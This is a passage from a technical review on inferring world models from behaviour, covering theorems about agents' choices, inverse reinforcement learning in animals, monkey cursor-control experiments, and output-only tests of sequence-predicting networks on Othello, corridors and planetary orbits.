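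1 / (2(m + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δP(1 − P) / (1 − 2δ)

| Ten tries, P = 0.3 | 2025 bound | Bound of Lu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| δ = 0 | 0.145 | 0.045 |
| δ = 0.1 | 0.153 | 0.083 |

The newer bound is much tighter for capable agents and short goals, but its second term doesn't shrink as the number of tries increases. At δ = 0.1, the older bound is tighter after about 290 tries. The newer goals also involve choices between outcomes that are closer in probability. Exactly 2 slips is 87.5% as likely as exactly 3, so a robot with a failure rate of only 0.125 could switch too early.

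The larger limitation is that the algorithm takes the true probability as an input. It uses the agent's choices alone to work out a range for that probability, and issues a certificate only if the true value lies inside. An investigator must therefore already know how slippery the rug is, and learns only whether the robot's choices agree with that value. This is still useful for auditing an agent in a simulator, where the true probabilities are available, and Lu and colleagues present it as an audit of limited scope.

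In a small grid world, they report an error bound of 0.0067 at n = 100, while the 2025 formula gives 0.0531 for the same n. The comparison is a little unfair because n counts tries in their formula but sub-goals in the 2025 one. With 100 tries, the 2025 bound would be about 0.037.

They also built a maze with 625 states. When they put a key and a door at certified transitions, the agent fetched the key and opened the door by near-optimal routes. When they put a pen and paper at transitions that had failed certification, it behaved erratically and often got stuck in loops. The certificates were calculated using the true probabilities, so it isn't surprising that they picked out the transitions where the agent's model was right. But the maze shows how badly a long plan can go when it depends on uncertified transitions.

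An agent's bad choices are harder to interpret. Lu and colleagues show that any world model in which those choices look competent must differ from the real world in at least one transition. The agent might have such a model, or it might have an accurate model and plan badly. Lu and colleagues don't claim to be able to tell which.

### Random choices and hidden states

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes two assumptions from the 2025 theorem. The agent may now choose at random, as long as its failure rate is below one half. If a failure rate of one half were allowed, the agent could toss a coin to pick its first move on every either-or goal, and its choices would reveal nothing about the rug. Allowing random choices weakens the guarantee. For a perfect robot and ten tries, the bound rises from 0.145 to 0.32.

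The result also holds when the agent sees only part of the state, even if every place in the house looks the same to the robot. The robot doesn't need to know where it is, because if it wanders at random it will eventually drive forward from the right spot ten times without knowing it. It only has to judge beforehand which number of slips is more likely.

Cifuentes traces this oddity to the goals, which refer to the true state of the world rather than to what the agent observes. If the goals referred to observations, a robot that saw the same thing everywhere could be optimal without knowing any transition probabilities. The result might also fail under a time penalty, since wandering at random would no longer be a good policy. People who give a robot a task usually want it to be able to tell when it has finished, so the extension covers less than its title suggests.

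Cifuentes also simplifies the questions. The original goals each cover many sequences, since three slips in ten tries can occur in 120 orders. The investigator needs only two sequences, and can have the robot choose between a slip on the first try and s tries in a row without one. If the slip probability is 0.3, the chance of going three tries without a slip is 0.34 and the chance of going four is 0.24, so a perfect robot prefers the run at s = 3 and the slip at s = 4. Those two choices already put the slip probability between 0.276 and 0.318. In general, the error with such goals falls as (log n)/n, which is faster than 1/√n.

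### Whether the agent has a model inside it

Richens and colleagues conclude that an agent cannot be trained to handle long and varied goals without learning a world model. They prove only that the agent's policy determines the transition function to within the bound, and they acknowledge that this doesn't prove the agent uses a model to plan.

In the rug example, the investigator's estimate depends on ten first moves, one for each r from 0 to 9. A robot could store these moves in a list, with "turn left" for r below 3 and "drive forward" from 3 upwards. She would recover the same 0.25, even though nothing in the robot would represent the probability of slipping. The list would also be useless for any other goal. At ten entries per transition, a list of 20,000 entries would cover every transition in an environment with 20 states and 5 actions.

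Such a list becomes less plausible as the number of possible goals grows. By Cifuentes's count, that number grows doubly exponentially with depth, so no agent could store an answer to each goal. An agent that handles new goals needs a compact way to generate the answers, and a transition function is the obvious candidate. But this argument rests on limited memory, like Wentworth's bottleneck argument, and isn't part of the theorem. To find out whether a network works out its moves from a stored model, researchers have to examine its internals, as those who study planning in networks do.

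The procedure can also miss a model that exists. A robot that knows exactly how slippery the rug is, but miscalculates its odds over ten tries, will switch at the wrong point. Richens and colleagues accept that a probe might find the model in such a case. But their method needs no access to activations and no refitting for each new agent. It does need an agent that understands goals like "slip at most three times in ten". They suggest trying it on some recent agents that accept instructions in temporal logic, a formal language for such goals.

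They also distrust interventions as a test, arguing in a footnote that relying on them comes close to assuming a causal model in order to prove that there is one. The worry seems overstated, because an intervention can fail, as it sometimes did in the experiment on countries and capitals that Williams discusses.

### Recovering what the agent believes

In the 2025 theorem, the estimate describes the room, and the robot's competence guarantees that the estimate is accurate. But suppose the robot wrongly expects to slip half the time. It will switch at r = 5, and the algorithm will return 0.45. At r = 4, the robot chooses the goal of more than four slips, which has a 0.15 chance on the real rug, over an alternative with a 0.85 chance. It performs poorly, but its choices make sense given what it believes.

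In a variant for this case, Richens and colleagues calculate the chances of success from the agent's own model instead of the real environment, so δ measures how far the agent's choices fall short of the best ones according to that model. The algorithm and the bound stay the same, but the result is now the agent's model, whether or not it is accurate. Because the variant assumes that the agent has a model and acts on it fairly consistently, researchers cannot use it to show that the agent has one.

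Savage's representation theorem, a classic result in decision theory, also derives beliefs from choices. It shows that an agent whose preferences satisfy certain axioms of rationality behaves *as if* it had particular beliefs and a particular utility function, and chose the action with the highest expected utility. Recovering those beliefs requires the agent's ranking of all the available actions, whereas Richens and colleagues need only the action it picks. They add that most current AI systems violate Savage's axioms.

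The beliefs in Savage's theorem describe an agent's choices and need not match the world or anything inside the agent. Richens and colleagues give the example of an agent that acts at random. An investigator may be able to assign it beliefs and a utility function, but it doesn't need a world model to act this way. Their main theorem avoids this problem by requiring the agent to succeed in the real environment, which consistent choices alone don't guarantee.

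The investigator also has to know the agent's goal. Planning derives a policy from a world model and a goal. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the goal from a policy and a world model, and Richens and colleagues derive the world model from a policy and a goal. Without knowing the goal, the investigator cannot tell whether a robot that keeps turning left expects to slip a lot or was built to favour left turns. She can avoid this problem with a machine that takes instructions by setting the goals herself, but with an animal she may mistake an unusual goal for a false belief.

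## Inferring an animal's model from its actions

Nobody can set a rat's goals, so an investigator has to infer both what the rat expects and what it wants. The world model she is looking for is again predictive. It is the animal's own version of the transition function.

### One wait, two explanations

Suppose an animal feeds from a closed box. At each time step, food appears in an empty box with probability 0.15 and disappears from a full one with probability 0.05. The animal has just emptied the box and must decide when to press the button that opens it again. If it wrongly assumes rates of 0.20 and 0.10, it will expect food too soon:

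| Steps since it emptied the box | Chance of food, true rates | Chance of food, assumed rates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.27 | 0.34 |
| 3 | 0.37 | 0.44 |

The animal might press as soon as the chance of food exceeds the effort of a press, measured in portions of food. It would then wait three steps if it knew the true rates and the effort was 0.30, but also if it had the wrong rates and the effort was 0.35. Someone who sees only the wait can't tell whether the animal knows the true rates or has the wrong ones and finds pressing more of an effort.

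Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey how economists and machine-learning researchers infer preferences from sequences of choices. Both fields start from the value of taking action a in state s:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + β Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

Here r is the immediate reward, β discounts the future, and V is the value of the state that follows. r and V represent what the animal wants, and p represents what it expects. Its choices depend only on Q, so a mistake in p can cancel out a difference in r.

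The investigator also has to assume something about how well the animal plans. A rat that walks away from food may dislike it, or may like it but be bad at planning how to get it. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) argues that nobody can infer rewards from behaviour without assumptions about the planning, even if they favour the simplest explanation. It also argues that watching the agent in many tasks need not help.

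If she assumes the animal plans sensibly, she can hold either the expectation or the goal fixed. A transparent box lets the animal see the food, so its beliefs about the rates no longer matter. She can shrink the portion until the animal stops pressing. An animal with a press cost of 0.30 will still press for a portion of 0.33, but one with a press cost of 0.35 won't.

*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) generalises this idea. With the right choice of environments, an observer can determine an agent's rewards except for differences that never affect behaviour, such as a change of scale. But the agent has to act optimally in each environment, so an animal would need time to learn each one, whereas people can answer questions instead. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) simulated two people with the same goal and very different beliefs choosing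 between pairs of short action sequences, and its method recovered the same goal from both.

### Changing the food or the route

Psychologists were separating knowledge from motivation long before anyone wrote these equations. In the *latent learning* experiments that Tolman used to argue for cognitive maps, rats wandered through a maze for days without finding food. When the experimenters put food at the end, the rats' errors fell almost at once to the level of rats that had always found food there. They must have learned something about the layout earlier, when they had little reason to show it.

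Detour experiments keep the animal's goal the same and change its environment. Tolman and Honzik gave rats three routes to food, and the rats came to prefer the shortest, then the middle one, then the longest. The two shorter routes shared a final stretch. When the experimenters blocked that stretch, rats that ran into the block tended to go back and take the longest route without trying the middle one. A rat that had learned only a ranking of routes should have tried the middle one next.

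*Outcome devaluation* makes an animal stop wanting a particular reward. *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* (Akam, Costa and Dayan, 2015) describes the usual procedure. Experimenters train an animal to press two levers, each for a different flavour of pellet. In another setting, they make the animal ill after it eats one of the flavours. Then they bring back both levers but deliver no pellets. An animal that predicts what each lever produces should now avoid the lever for the flavour that made it ill, while an animal that presses out of habit should press both equally.

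Experimenters withhold the pellets because otherwise the animal could learn during the test that one lever leads to something nasty. They use two levers because, with only one, less pressing might just mean that the animal is sick and doing less of everything.

Animals tend to pass this test early in training and can start failing it after a lot of practice. An animal that fails may therefore still know what the lever does but no longer use that knowledge. Passing shows that the animal has a very small predictive model, with one step and two outcomes.

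### The two-step task

Devaluation yields roughly one good measurement per animal. To get hundreds from each person, Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011), in *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors*, had 17 people complete 201 trials each. On each trial, the participant first chose between two symbols, A and B. Choosing A led to screen a 70% of the time and to screen b otherwise, with the odds reversed for B. Each screen offered two more options, which paid out with probabilities that drifted slowly between 0.25 and 0.75. The participants knew that each symbol usually led to one of the screens, but had to find out which.

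Suppose someone chooses A, lands on b against the odds, and wins. *Model-free* learning strengthens whatever action came before a reward, so it makes A more likely next time. *Model-based* learning works out where each choice leads:

value of A = 0.7 × value of a + 0.3 × value of b

If the win raises the value of b by 0.10, the value of A rises by 0.03 and the value of B by 0.07. A person who plans should therefore become more likely to switch to B. The two kinds of learning predict different effects on the chance of repeating the first choice:

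| Last trial | Model-free | Model-based |
|---|---|---|
| Usual screen, win | Higher | Higher |
| Unusual screen, win | Higher | Lower |
| Usual screen, no win | Lower | Lower |
| Unusual screen, no win | Lower | Higher |

People used both model-free and model-based strategies. They were more likely to repeat a choice after a win, but the effect also depended on whether the choice had led to its usual screen. When Daw and colleagues fitted a mixture of the two strategies, the median weight was 61% for model-free learning and 39% for model-based. Brain scans showed a similar mixture in the ventral striatum, a region that researchers had linked to model-free learning. The signal there was more model-based in people whose choices showed more planning.

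Planning doesn't win more rewards in this task, however. In simulations by Akam and colleagues, the best model-based player won 55.7% of trials and the best model-free player 55.8%. People who have had the rules explained may plan anyway, but an animal has little reason to. Akam and colleagues therefore studied a version in which planning helps more. The usual screen came up 80% of the time, and one screen gave a reward 80% of the time and the other 20%, with these odds swapping occasionally. In this version, the model-based player won 64.9% of trials and the model-free player 59.4%.

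The clearer payoff made the choices harder to interpret. Even the simple model-free player now appeared to plan, because trials with different outcomes tended to start from different preferences. Adding a term for the tendency to repeat correct choices fixed that. It didn't fix the problem of a cleverer habit, which needs only four rules:

- after a win on a, choose A
- after a win on b, choose B
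- after a loss on a, choose B
- after a loss on b, choose A

This player has the same pattern as the model-based column above but never predicts where a choice will lead. An experimenter could detect it by checking the effect of earlier trials, because only the last trial affects its choices, whereas the effect of older wins and losses on a planner fades gradually. That check would miss another strategy, which keeps a running estimate of which screen is currently the good one and has a fixed choice for each case. This strategy won about as often as the planner, and Akam and colleagues could distinguish the two only by fitting both strategies to the choices in full.

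Whether this last player has a world model depends on the definition. It has a state representation and assumes that the good screen changes now and then, but it doesn't represent what its own choices do. *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* uses a version of the task that blocks such strategies by occasionally reversing which choice usually leads to which screen. After a reversal, the fixed rule "if b is good, choose B" gives the wrong choice, but a planner can adjust.

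Researchers still use the task to measure how much people plan. *Disentangling the Component Processes in Complex Planning Impairments Following Ventromedial Prefrontal Lesions*, a January 2025 study of brain damage, fits separate strengths for the model-based and model-free influences on choices. The analysis puts the transition probabilities into the equation for the model-based value, so it can estimate how strongly a model of the task influences someone's choices, but it can't show whether that person thinks, for example, that the odds are 60 to 40.

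### Searching for the beliefs that make sense of the actions

To recover what the model contains, an investigator has to allow for the animal being wrong about the task. In *Inverse Rational Control*, Wu, Schrater and Pitkow (2018) assume that an animal takes the actions that would earn it the most reward if its own understanding of the task were correct. They infer both the animal's rewards and its model, whereas inverse reinforcement learning normally infers only the rewards and inverse optimal control only the model.

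Their task has two feeding boxes like the one described earlier, with a resting place between them. Each box shows a colour that hints at whether it holds food. Since the animal can't see inside, it has to act on a *belief state*, which here gives the probability that each box is full. After taking action a and observing o, it updates its belief b:

b′(s′) ∝ O(o | s′, a) Σ T(s′ | s, a) b(s)

T is the transition function the animal assumes, and summing over the old states s carries the belief forward one step, as in the rows of the first table. O is the probability the animal assigns to each observation in each state, so seeing a reddish color, which hints at food, raises its estimate of the probability that the box is full. The animal then chooses an action with probability proportional to exp(Q(b, a)/τ), so it picks the action with the highest Q more reliably when τ is smaller.

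The investigator puts the unknown parameters into one list, θ, which includes the rates the animal assumes, how reliable it assumes the colours are, and its costs of pressing and travelling. For any θ, she can solve the animal's planning problem and calculate how probable its recorded actions would have been, given what it saw. She then searches for the θ that makes those actions most probable. Because the animal's beliefs are hidden, the method alternates between estimating them at each moment from the current θ and improving θ given those estimates.

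Wu and colleagues tested the method on a simulated forager with wrong beliefs. One of its boxes had the true and assumed rates in the first table, and each press carried a penalty of 0.3. From 5,000 time steps, they recovered parameters close to the real ones and inferred beliefs that correlated strongly with the forager's. The fit still seems to have overestimated the forager's optimism about food and compensated by overestimating the penalty for a press. The same trade-off produced the two explanations for a three-step wait.

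They also built a second forager from the recovered parameters and found that it behaved much like the original. This suggests that the recovered parameters can be used to predict behaviour. But the two foragers were hard to tell apart even though their beliefs and costs differed somewhat, so the match in behaviour is weaker evidence that the recovered beliefs are correct.

Later papers extended the method but still used simulated animals. *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* (2019) applied it to continuous movement, using a neuroscience task in which the animal catches fireflies in virtual reality. *Rational thoughts in neural codes* (2020) added simulated neural activity so that researchers could look for the inferred beliefs in it. Simulation is a sensible place to start because researchers can compare the inferred beliefs with the true ones.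 But a simulated forager is designed to meet the method's assumptions. If a real animal followed the four-rule habit, the method would still produce a best-fitting set of beliefs, even though they would not correspond to anything inside the animal.

The method also assumes that the investigator sees everything the animal sees. If a rat could smell the food, it would press at the right moments for reasons missing from the data, and the investigator might infer from the fit that it has odd beliefs about the rates. Economists use the same formula for choice probabilities, but they attribute the apparent randomness to things the decision-maker can observe but the researcher can't, as Rawat and Rust explain.

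### Monkeys steering a cursor

Golub, Yu and Chase (2015), in *Internal models for interpreting neural population activity during sensorimotor control*, found a setting with much less to guess. They recorded from the motor cortex of two monkeys, typically picking up 26 neural units (single neurons or small clusters) in one and 39 in the other. A computer turned the activity into the movement of a cursor, and the monkeys earned water by steering it to a target. The researchers knew the goal, because a thirsty monkey with a lit target presumably wants to reach it. They had every command that moved the cursor, and they had written the rule connecting the two:

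xₜ = A xₜ₋₁ + B uₜ + b

Here x is the cursor's position and velocity, u is the recorded activity, and B determines which way each unit pushes the cursor. Nobody has an equation like this relating neural activity to the movement of a monkey's arm.

New information on the screen took about 100 milliseconds to affect the recorded activity in one monkey and 133 in the other. Yet the monkeys' commands pointed most accurately at the target from roughly where the cursor was at that moment, rather than from where the monkeys had last seen it, so the monkeys were apparently predicting its position.

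*Internal model estimation* describes that prediction with the monkey's own version of the mapping, marked with a tilde. It starts from the last position p and velocity v that the monkey could have seen, τ steps ago, and works forward to the present:

p̃ₖ = p̃ₖ₋₁ + ṽₖ₋₁Δ

ṽₖ = Ã ṽₖ₋₁ + B̃ uₖ + b̃ + noise

Δ is the length of a time step, 33 milliseconds in the software. A last equation supplies the goal by assuming that the monkey aims straight at the target, G, from where it thinks the cursor is:

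G = p̃ₜ + αₜṽₜ + noise

The number αₜ can be any nonnegative number, so the assumption constrains direction but not speed. The fitting procedure searches for the Ã, B̃ and b̃ that best satisfy all three equations over many trials.

An invented example with two neurons shows how one command can be both wrong and sensible. The target is at (10, 10). The monkey last saw the cursor two steps ago, at rest at (0, 0). In each step since then, neuron 1 has fired twice and neuron 2 has fired four times. For simplicity, Ã and b̃ are zero and each step lasts one unit of time.

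| Invented numbers | True mapping | Inferred mapping |
|---|---|---|
| Push from one spike of neuron 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Push from one spike of neuron 2 | (0, 1) | (0.25, 0.75) |
| Velocity from the command | (2, 4) | (3, 3) |
| Cursor position now | (2, 4) | (3, 3) |
| Direction from there to the target | (8, 6) | (7, 7) |
| Aiming error | 27° | 0° |

The cursor is at (2, 4) and heading too steeply, so it will miss the target. Under the inferred mapping, the monkey believes the cursor is at (3, 3) and on course. Infinitely many mappings would fit a single command, so the inferred one is interesting only if it also puts commands that weren't used to fit it on course.

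On trials not used to fit them, the inferred models explained about 65% of the cursor's aiming errors (70% in one monkey and 59% in the other). On some trials the cursor wandered, even though the monkey's neural activity would have moved it toward the target throughout if the inferred model had been correct. Golub and colleagues conclude that most of the errors that looked like noise or inattention came from the monkey steering competently with a mistaken model.

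Another possible explanation is that the inferred mapping was merely a better way to decode where the monkey wanted to go. With dozens of units and only two directions of movement, a mapping could filter out noise by chance. Golub and colleagues tested this by simulating a monkey with a perfectly accurate model and adding noise taken from the real recordings. In the simulation, the true mapping gave smaller errors than the inferred one, the opposite of the result from the real data.

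I think the better evidence comes from changing the mapping. In one monkey, the researchers rotated the directions in which some units pushed the cursor. Over the following trials, the inferred model moved towards the new mapping, and it moved back when they restored the old one. We would expect the monkey's beliefs about the cursor to change with the mapping, but we have no obvious reason to expect this of a decoder fitted to fixed intentions.

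The 65% figure is much weaker evidence about prediction during the delay. Golub and colleagues tried several versions of the model, including one with no forward prediction, and all had similar errors on held-out trials. Most of the explanatory power came from B̃, the monkey's apparent belief about what each unit does. The evidence for prediction comes from the separate finding about the position from which the commands pointed.

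The method also needs the neural recordings. When the researchers replaced the neural activity with the cursor's movements, the inferred models no longer explained the errors, because many patterns of activity produce the same movement and the movements don't show which pattern occurred. *Constraints on neural redundancy* (Hennig, Golub and colleagues, 2018), a study of these interchangeable patterns, later used the method to allow for monkeys misjudging the mapping from activity to movement.

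### Recent work on people and mice

People can provide detailed records without electrodes. *Tracking the contribution of inductive bias to individualised internal models* infers a separate model for each person from response times to a sequence with a hidden pattern, and tracks how that model changes over several days. The method combines a model that predicts the next item with a rule that turns the strength of the prediction into a response time, as *Identifying Transfer Learning in the Reshaping of Inductive Biases* explains. The person's goal hardly matters in such a task, but the investigator has to trust the rule. The inferred models also predicted responses in other tasks and with other sequences, which gives some reason to trust the rule.

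*Belief updating in decision-variable space*, published in June 2025, describes how people judge size with an even smaller model. It has two parts, a bell curve for the sizes a person expects and another for the error in what they see. The best guess is then a weighted average:

estimate = w × size seen + (1 − w) × size expected

When the person's vision is less reliable, w is smaller and their guess is closer to what they expected. This model describes how stimuli arise but not what actions do, so it is very different from a map of a maze.

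Eye movements may be a better way to infer beliefs that change from moment to moment. *Computational elements of natural vision*, a review from October 2025, discusses a task in which people watch two locations for events, and the chance of an event at each location keeps changing. Where they look depends on what they currently expect, not on what stands out in the image. The task resembles the problem of the two feeding boxes, except that looking takes much less effort than walking over and pressing a button.

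Researchers who study freely moving animals often infer an animal's goal without modelling its beliefs. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) analysed mice exploring an arena, with their behaviour divided into ten kinds of short movement, such as grooming and sniffing. It treats the current movement as the state and the next movement as the action. Because the action is also the next state, the mouse cannot be wrong about what its action will lead to, and the method can explain its behaviour entirely in terms of reward. The study compared the inferred rewards with dopamine recordings from the same mice and concluded that behaviour alone can reveal detailed features of the dopamine signal.

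## Testing a sequence predictor by its outputs

A network that predicts sequences is much easier to test than a mouse, because an investigator can collect its next-token probabilities for any history. The obvious test is whether its most probable next token is legal, and many networks pass almost perfectly. Researchers have since devised harder tests that still use only outputs. Most of these test for a predictive world model, because whether a long series of moves is legal depends on what each move changes. The inductive bias probe is an exception, since it tests only for the state.

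### Why legal next moves prove little

A robot vacuum moves along a corridor five squares long, starting on square 1. At each step it goes left (L), goes right (R) or stays (S). The only illegal moves are L from square 1 and R from square 5. A program that always predicts S will never make an illegal prediction, even though it doesn't track the robot's position.

The random Connect 4 player described earlier scores above 99% for the same reason. Vafa and colleagues prove that a predictor has fully recovered its world if it allows exactly the legal next moves after every possible history. But a predictor that is only nearly right about next moves can be entirely wrong about the world.

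Their criterion of treating the same state in the same way rests on the Myhill–Nerode theorem, a result from the 1950s. Under the theorem, two histories lead to the same state exactly when they allow the same continuations, so states that allow the same continuations count as one. In the corridor, RR and RSR both put the robot on square 3, so the same continuations are legal after both. Squares 2 and 3 allow the same three next moves, but they are different states because LL is legal only from square 3 and RRR only from square 2.

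### Compression, distinction and detours

The *compression* test takes two histories that lead to the same state and checks whether the network allows the same continuations after both. The *distinction* test takes two histories that lead to different states. It relies on continuations like LL, which are legal from one state and illegal from the other, and which have no shorter beginning that already separates the two. Vafa and colleagues call the set of these the *boundary* between the states. They report two numbers:

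- recall, the share of the true boundary that the network allows after one history but not after the other
- precision, the share of the network's own boundary that really does separate the two states

A predictor that always allows every move passes the compression test perfectly because it treats all histories alike, but its distinction recall is zero.

Real networks give every token some probability, so the investigator has to decide how probable a token must be to count as allowed. Vafa and colleagues mostly use a threshold of 0.01. For compression, they sample 30 continuations from the network after one history and check that every token in them also stays above the threshold after the other history. A single failure gives that pair of histories a score of zero. This test is strict, because even if each continuation had an independent 98% chance of passing, all 30 would pass only 55%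 of the time. A token with a probability of 0.011 after one history and 0.009 after the other also counts as a failure, though few people would consider that difference a sign of a different view of the world.

The *detour* test doesn't need a threshold. The network generates a sequence of moves, but the experimenters occasionally replace its move with another legal one, either chosen at random or the one to which the network assigns the lowest probability. Then they check whether the network's own moves stay legal.

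Vafa and colleagues applied all three tests to two networks that an earlier team had trained on transcripts of Othello, a game in which players place discs on an 8×8 board and flip their opponent's. One had learned from championship games and the other from synthetic ones. The two networks had scored about equally on simpler tests, including a probe for the board state.

| Test | Championship games | Synthetic games |
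|---|---|---|
| Compression | 0.00 | 0.98 |
| Distinction precision | 0.65 | 0.99 |
| Distinction recall | 0.27 | 1.00 |
| Fully legal games, no detours | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Fully legal games, 1% random detours | 0.66 | 0.99 |
| Fully legal games, 10% random detours | 0.05 | 0.97 |

The championship network's compression score of zero is hard to interpret. A network that predicts champions' moves should give a low probability to moves that are legal but foolish. It might also be right to expect different moves from two players who reached the same board by different openings, because a player's opening is evidence of how they play. Neither reason explains why the network played illegal moves after detours. The synthetic network's results show that a transformer can pass these tests, and that performance depends heavily on the choice of training games. Transformers trained on Manhattan taxi rides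 also did well on the simpler tests and badly on compression.

### Refitting the network on new labels

Vafa and colleagues (2025) use a test they call an *inductive bias probe* to examine how a network generalises to a new task. A small dataset can always be extrapolated in more than one way, so any learner must favour some patterns over others, and this preference is its *inductive bias*.

To measure this, they give every state a random label, 0 or 1, and build a dataset of 100 sequences, each with the label of the state it leads to. They fine-tune a copy of the network on that dataset, which means training it a little further, and record its predictions for other sequences. They do this for 100 datasets, each with fresh labels. They don't score accuracy, because some states won't appear among the 100 examples and have no right answer. They look only at which inputs receive the same prediction:

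R-IB = P(same prediction | same state)

D-IB = 1 − P(same prediction | different states)

R-IB measures whether the network *respects* states, and D-IB whether it *distinguishes* them. Suppose there are two states, A and B, with two inputs each, and the investigator refits the network four times:

| Labels of A and B | Predictions for A | Predictions for B | Same-state pairs that agree | Different-state pairs that agree |
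|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 2 of 2 | 4 of 4 |
| 0 and 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 2 of 2 | 0 of 4 |
| 1 and 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 1 of 2 | 2 of 4 |
| 1 and 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 2 of 2 | 4 of 4 |

Seven of the eight same-state pairs agree, so R-IB is 0.875. Ten of the 16 different-state pairs agree, so D-IB is 1 − 0.625 = 0.375. A perfect learner would predict 1, 1 for A in the third refit, raising R-IB to 1 and D-IB to 0.5. D-IB can't go higher on these labels because A and B share a label half the time. A network that always predicts 0 would score 1 on R-IB and 0 on D-IB, so the investigator needs both scores.

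Vafa and colleagues tried the probe on Othello and on a world exactly like the five-square corridor. They used several kinds of network, including LSTMs, an older recurrent design, and Mamba-2, a recent one. They rescaled the scores so that 0 is uninformative and 1 is perfect.

| Network | Corridor R-IB | Corridor D-IB | Othello R-IB | Othello D-IB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, untrained | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
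| Transformer, trained | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| LSTM, untrained | 0.46 | 0.72 | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| LSTM, trained | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Mamba-2, untrained | 0.24 | 0.79 | 0.47 | 0.90 |
| Mamba-2, trained | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

All the trained networks made legal predictions every time in the corridor and more than 99% of the time in Othello. Yet none reliably extrapolated by state, and the transformer did worst in the corridor. Scores in the corridor were high when it had two or three squares and fell as it got longer.

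The untrained rows in the Othello columns suggest a problem with the method. By these scores, a transformer trained on 20 million games was no better than an untrained one at respecting the board and worse at telling boards apart. But Vafa and colleagues also trained the networks on three new tasks that depend only on the board. On one of these, judging which colour has more discs, the transformer that had seen Othello games was right 96% of the time and the untrained one 75%, so its earlier training had clearly taught it something useful about the board. Across networks, though, better bias scores did go with better results on the new tasks, with correlations between 0.46 and 0.97. The Othello scores also come from a narrow set of inputs, 210 openings made up of the same ten moves in different orders. The researchers chose these so that a network couldn't do well just by noting which moves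 had occurred.

### What the networks group together

If these networks don't extrapolate by state, they may extrapolate by which next moves are legal, a coarser property that different states can share. In the corridor, squares 2, 3 and 4 all allow the same next moves, and in Othello many different boards have the same legal moves. Vafa and colleagues therefore split D-IB by whether the two states in a pair have the same legal moves. In Othello, the trained transformer scored 0.63 for pairs of boards with different legal moves but only 0.46 for pairs with the same legal moves. All five kinds of network showed this pattern in both worlds. When the researchers fine-tuned networks to output the whole board, the predicted board often had discs of the wrong colour but still allowed exactly the right next moves.

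*Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation, using a linear approximation of training to show that next-token prediction pulls the activations for two histories together mainly when the same token comes next. Histories that share a state but happen to continue differently in the data are not pulled together this way.

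An obvious remedy is to train the network to predict several tokens ahead. On random graphs of 100 nodes, Zhong and colleagues compared activations for routes with the same goal and the same next position, and found that their average similarity rose from 0.29 with one-token training to 0.44 with four-token training. But in a world with only two paths, A → C → E and B → D → E, learning to predict E two steps ahead also strengthened the network's prediction of a step from A to D, which never occurs. C and D both lead to E, so training made the network treat them more alike. Zhong and colleagues reduced the problem by also training each forecast to match the activations that the network actually reaches at that step.

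### Planets without gravity

Kepler predicted the planets' positions by fitting ellipses to their orbits. Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of force that also applies to tides and falling apples. Vafa and colleagues asked whether a transformer that predicts orbits also learns such a law.

They trained one with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems, each a sequence of positions at weekly or six-monthly intervals. Its predictions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. Then they applied a version of the inductive bias probe for continuous quantities. The state was now the planets' masses, relative positions and relative velocities, and each of the 100 small datasets gave values of a different linear function of that state. The refitted networks often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for nearly identical ones.

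They also fine-tuned the network to predict the force on each planet. For our own solar system, they trained it on 1% of the true force vectors, and it predicted the rest poorly. Next they had it predict the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems, and ran a program that searches for a formula to fit the predictions. Newton's law says F ∝ m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance. From five samples, the program returned five different formulas, including F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)) and F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁). As a control, they ran the same procedure on a simple predictor that received the true state, and the program recovered Newton's law from all five samples.

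The control had an advantage, though. The force on a planet is proportional to its mass, which the transformer could not have worked out from the orbit because a planet's mass has almost no effect on its path around a much heavier sun. The researchers partly made up for this by including two true force values from every test system in the training data. They also repeated the experiment with pairs of bodies of similar mass, where both masses can be worked out from the motion, and the formula was still wrong (F ∝ m₁/eʳ). The force vectors for our own solar system are probably the best evidence, because the researchers had scaled them so that they did not depend on the planet's mass.

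### Kepler instead of Newton

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Kepler to Newton* that three choices in the experiment's design caused the failure.

The original network received positions as tokens. Vafa and colleagues had cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins, and each bin started with its own random list of numbers, so neighbouring bins were no more alike than distant ones. The network had to learn from scratch which bins lie next to each other. When Liu and colleagues fitted a linear probe to the lists it had learned, they could recover the coordinates only with an R² of about 0.86. By that reading, a circular orbit came out as four fuzzy clouds. A network that can't measure distance accurately has little hope of finding a law that depends on it. In a simpler world of sine waves, they found that the error in the learned map followed

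1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × D^(−1.15) × V^(1.33)

where D is the number of training tokens and V the number of bins. Doubling the number of bins therefore takes about 2.2 times as much data to keep the map equally good.

The bins may cause another problem. For a short time step Δt, Newton's law gives the next position from the last two:

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt²

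Only the last term depends on gravity. Over a week it shifts the Earth by about 0.0145 times the Earth-Sun distance, which is about the width of one bin (0.0143). Jupiter's shift is about 1/27 as large, so a few successive tokens in the weekly data carry almost no information about the force on an outer planet. The six-monthly data don't have this problem for planets that far out.

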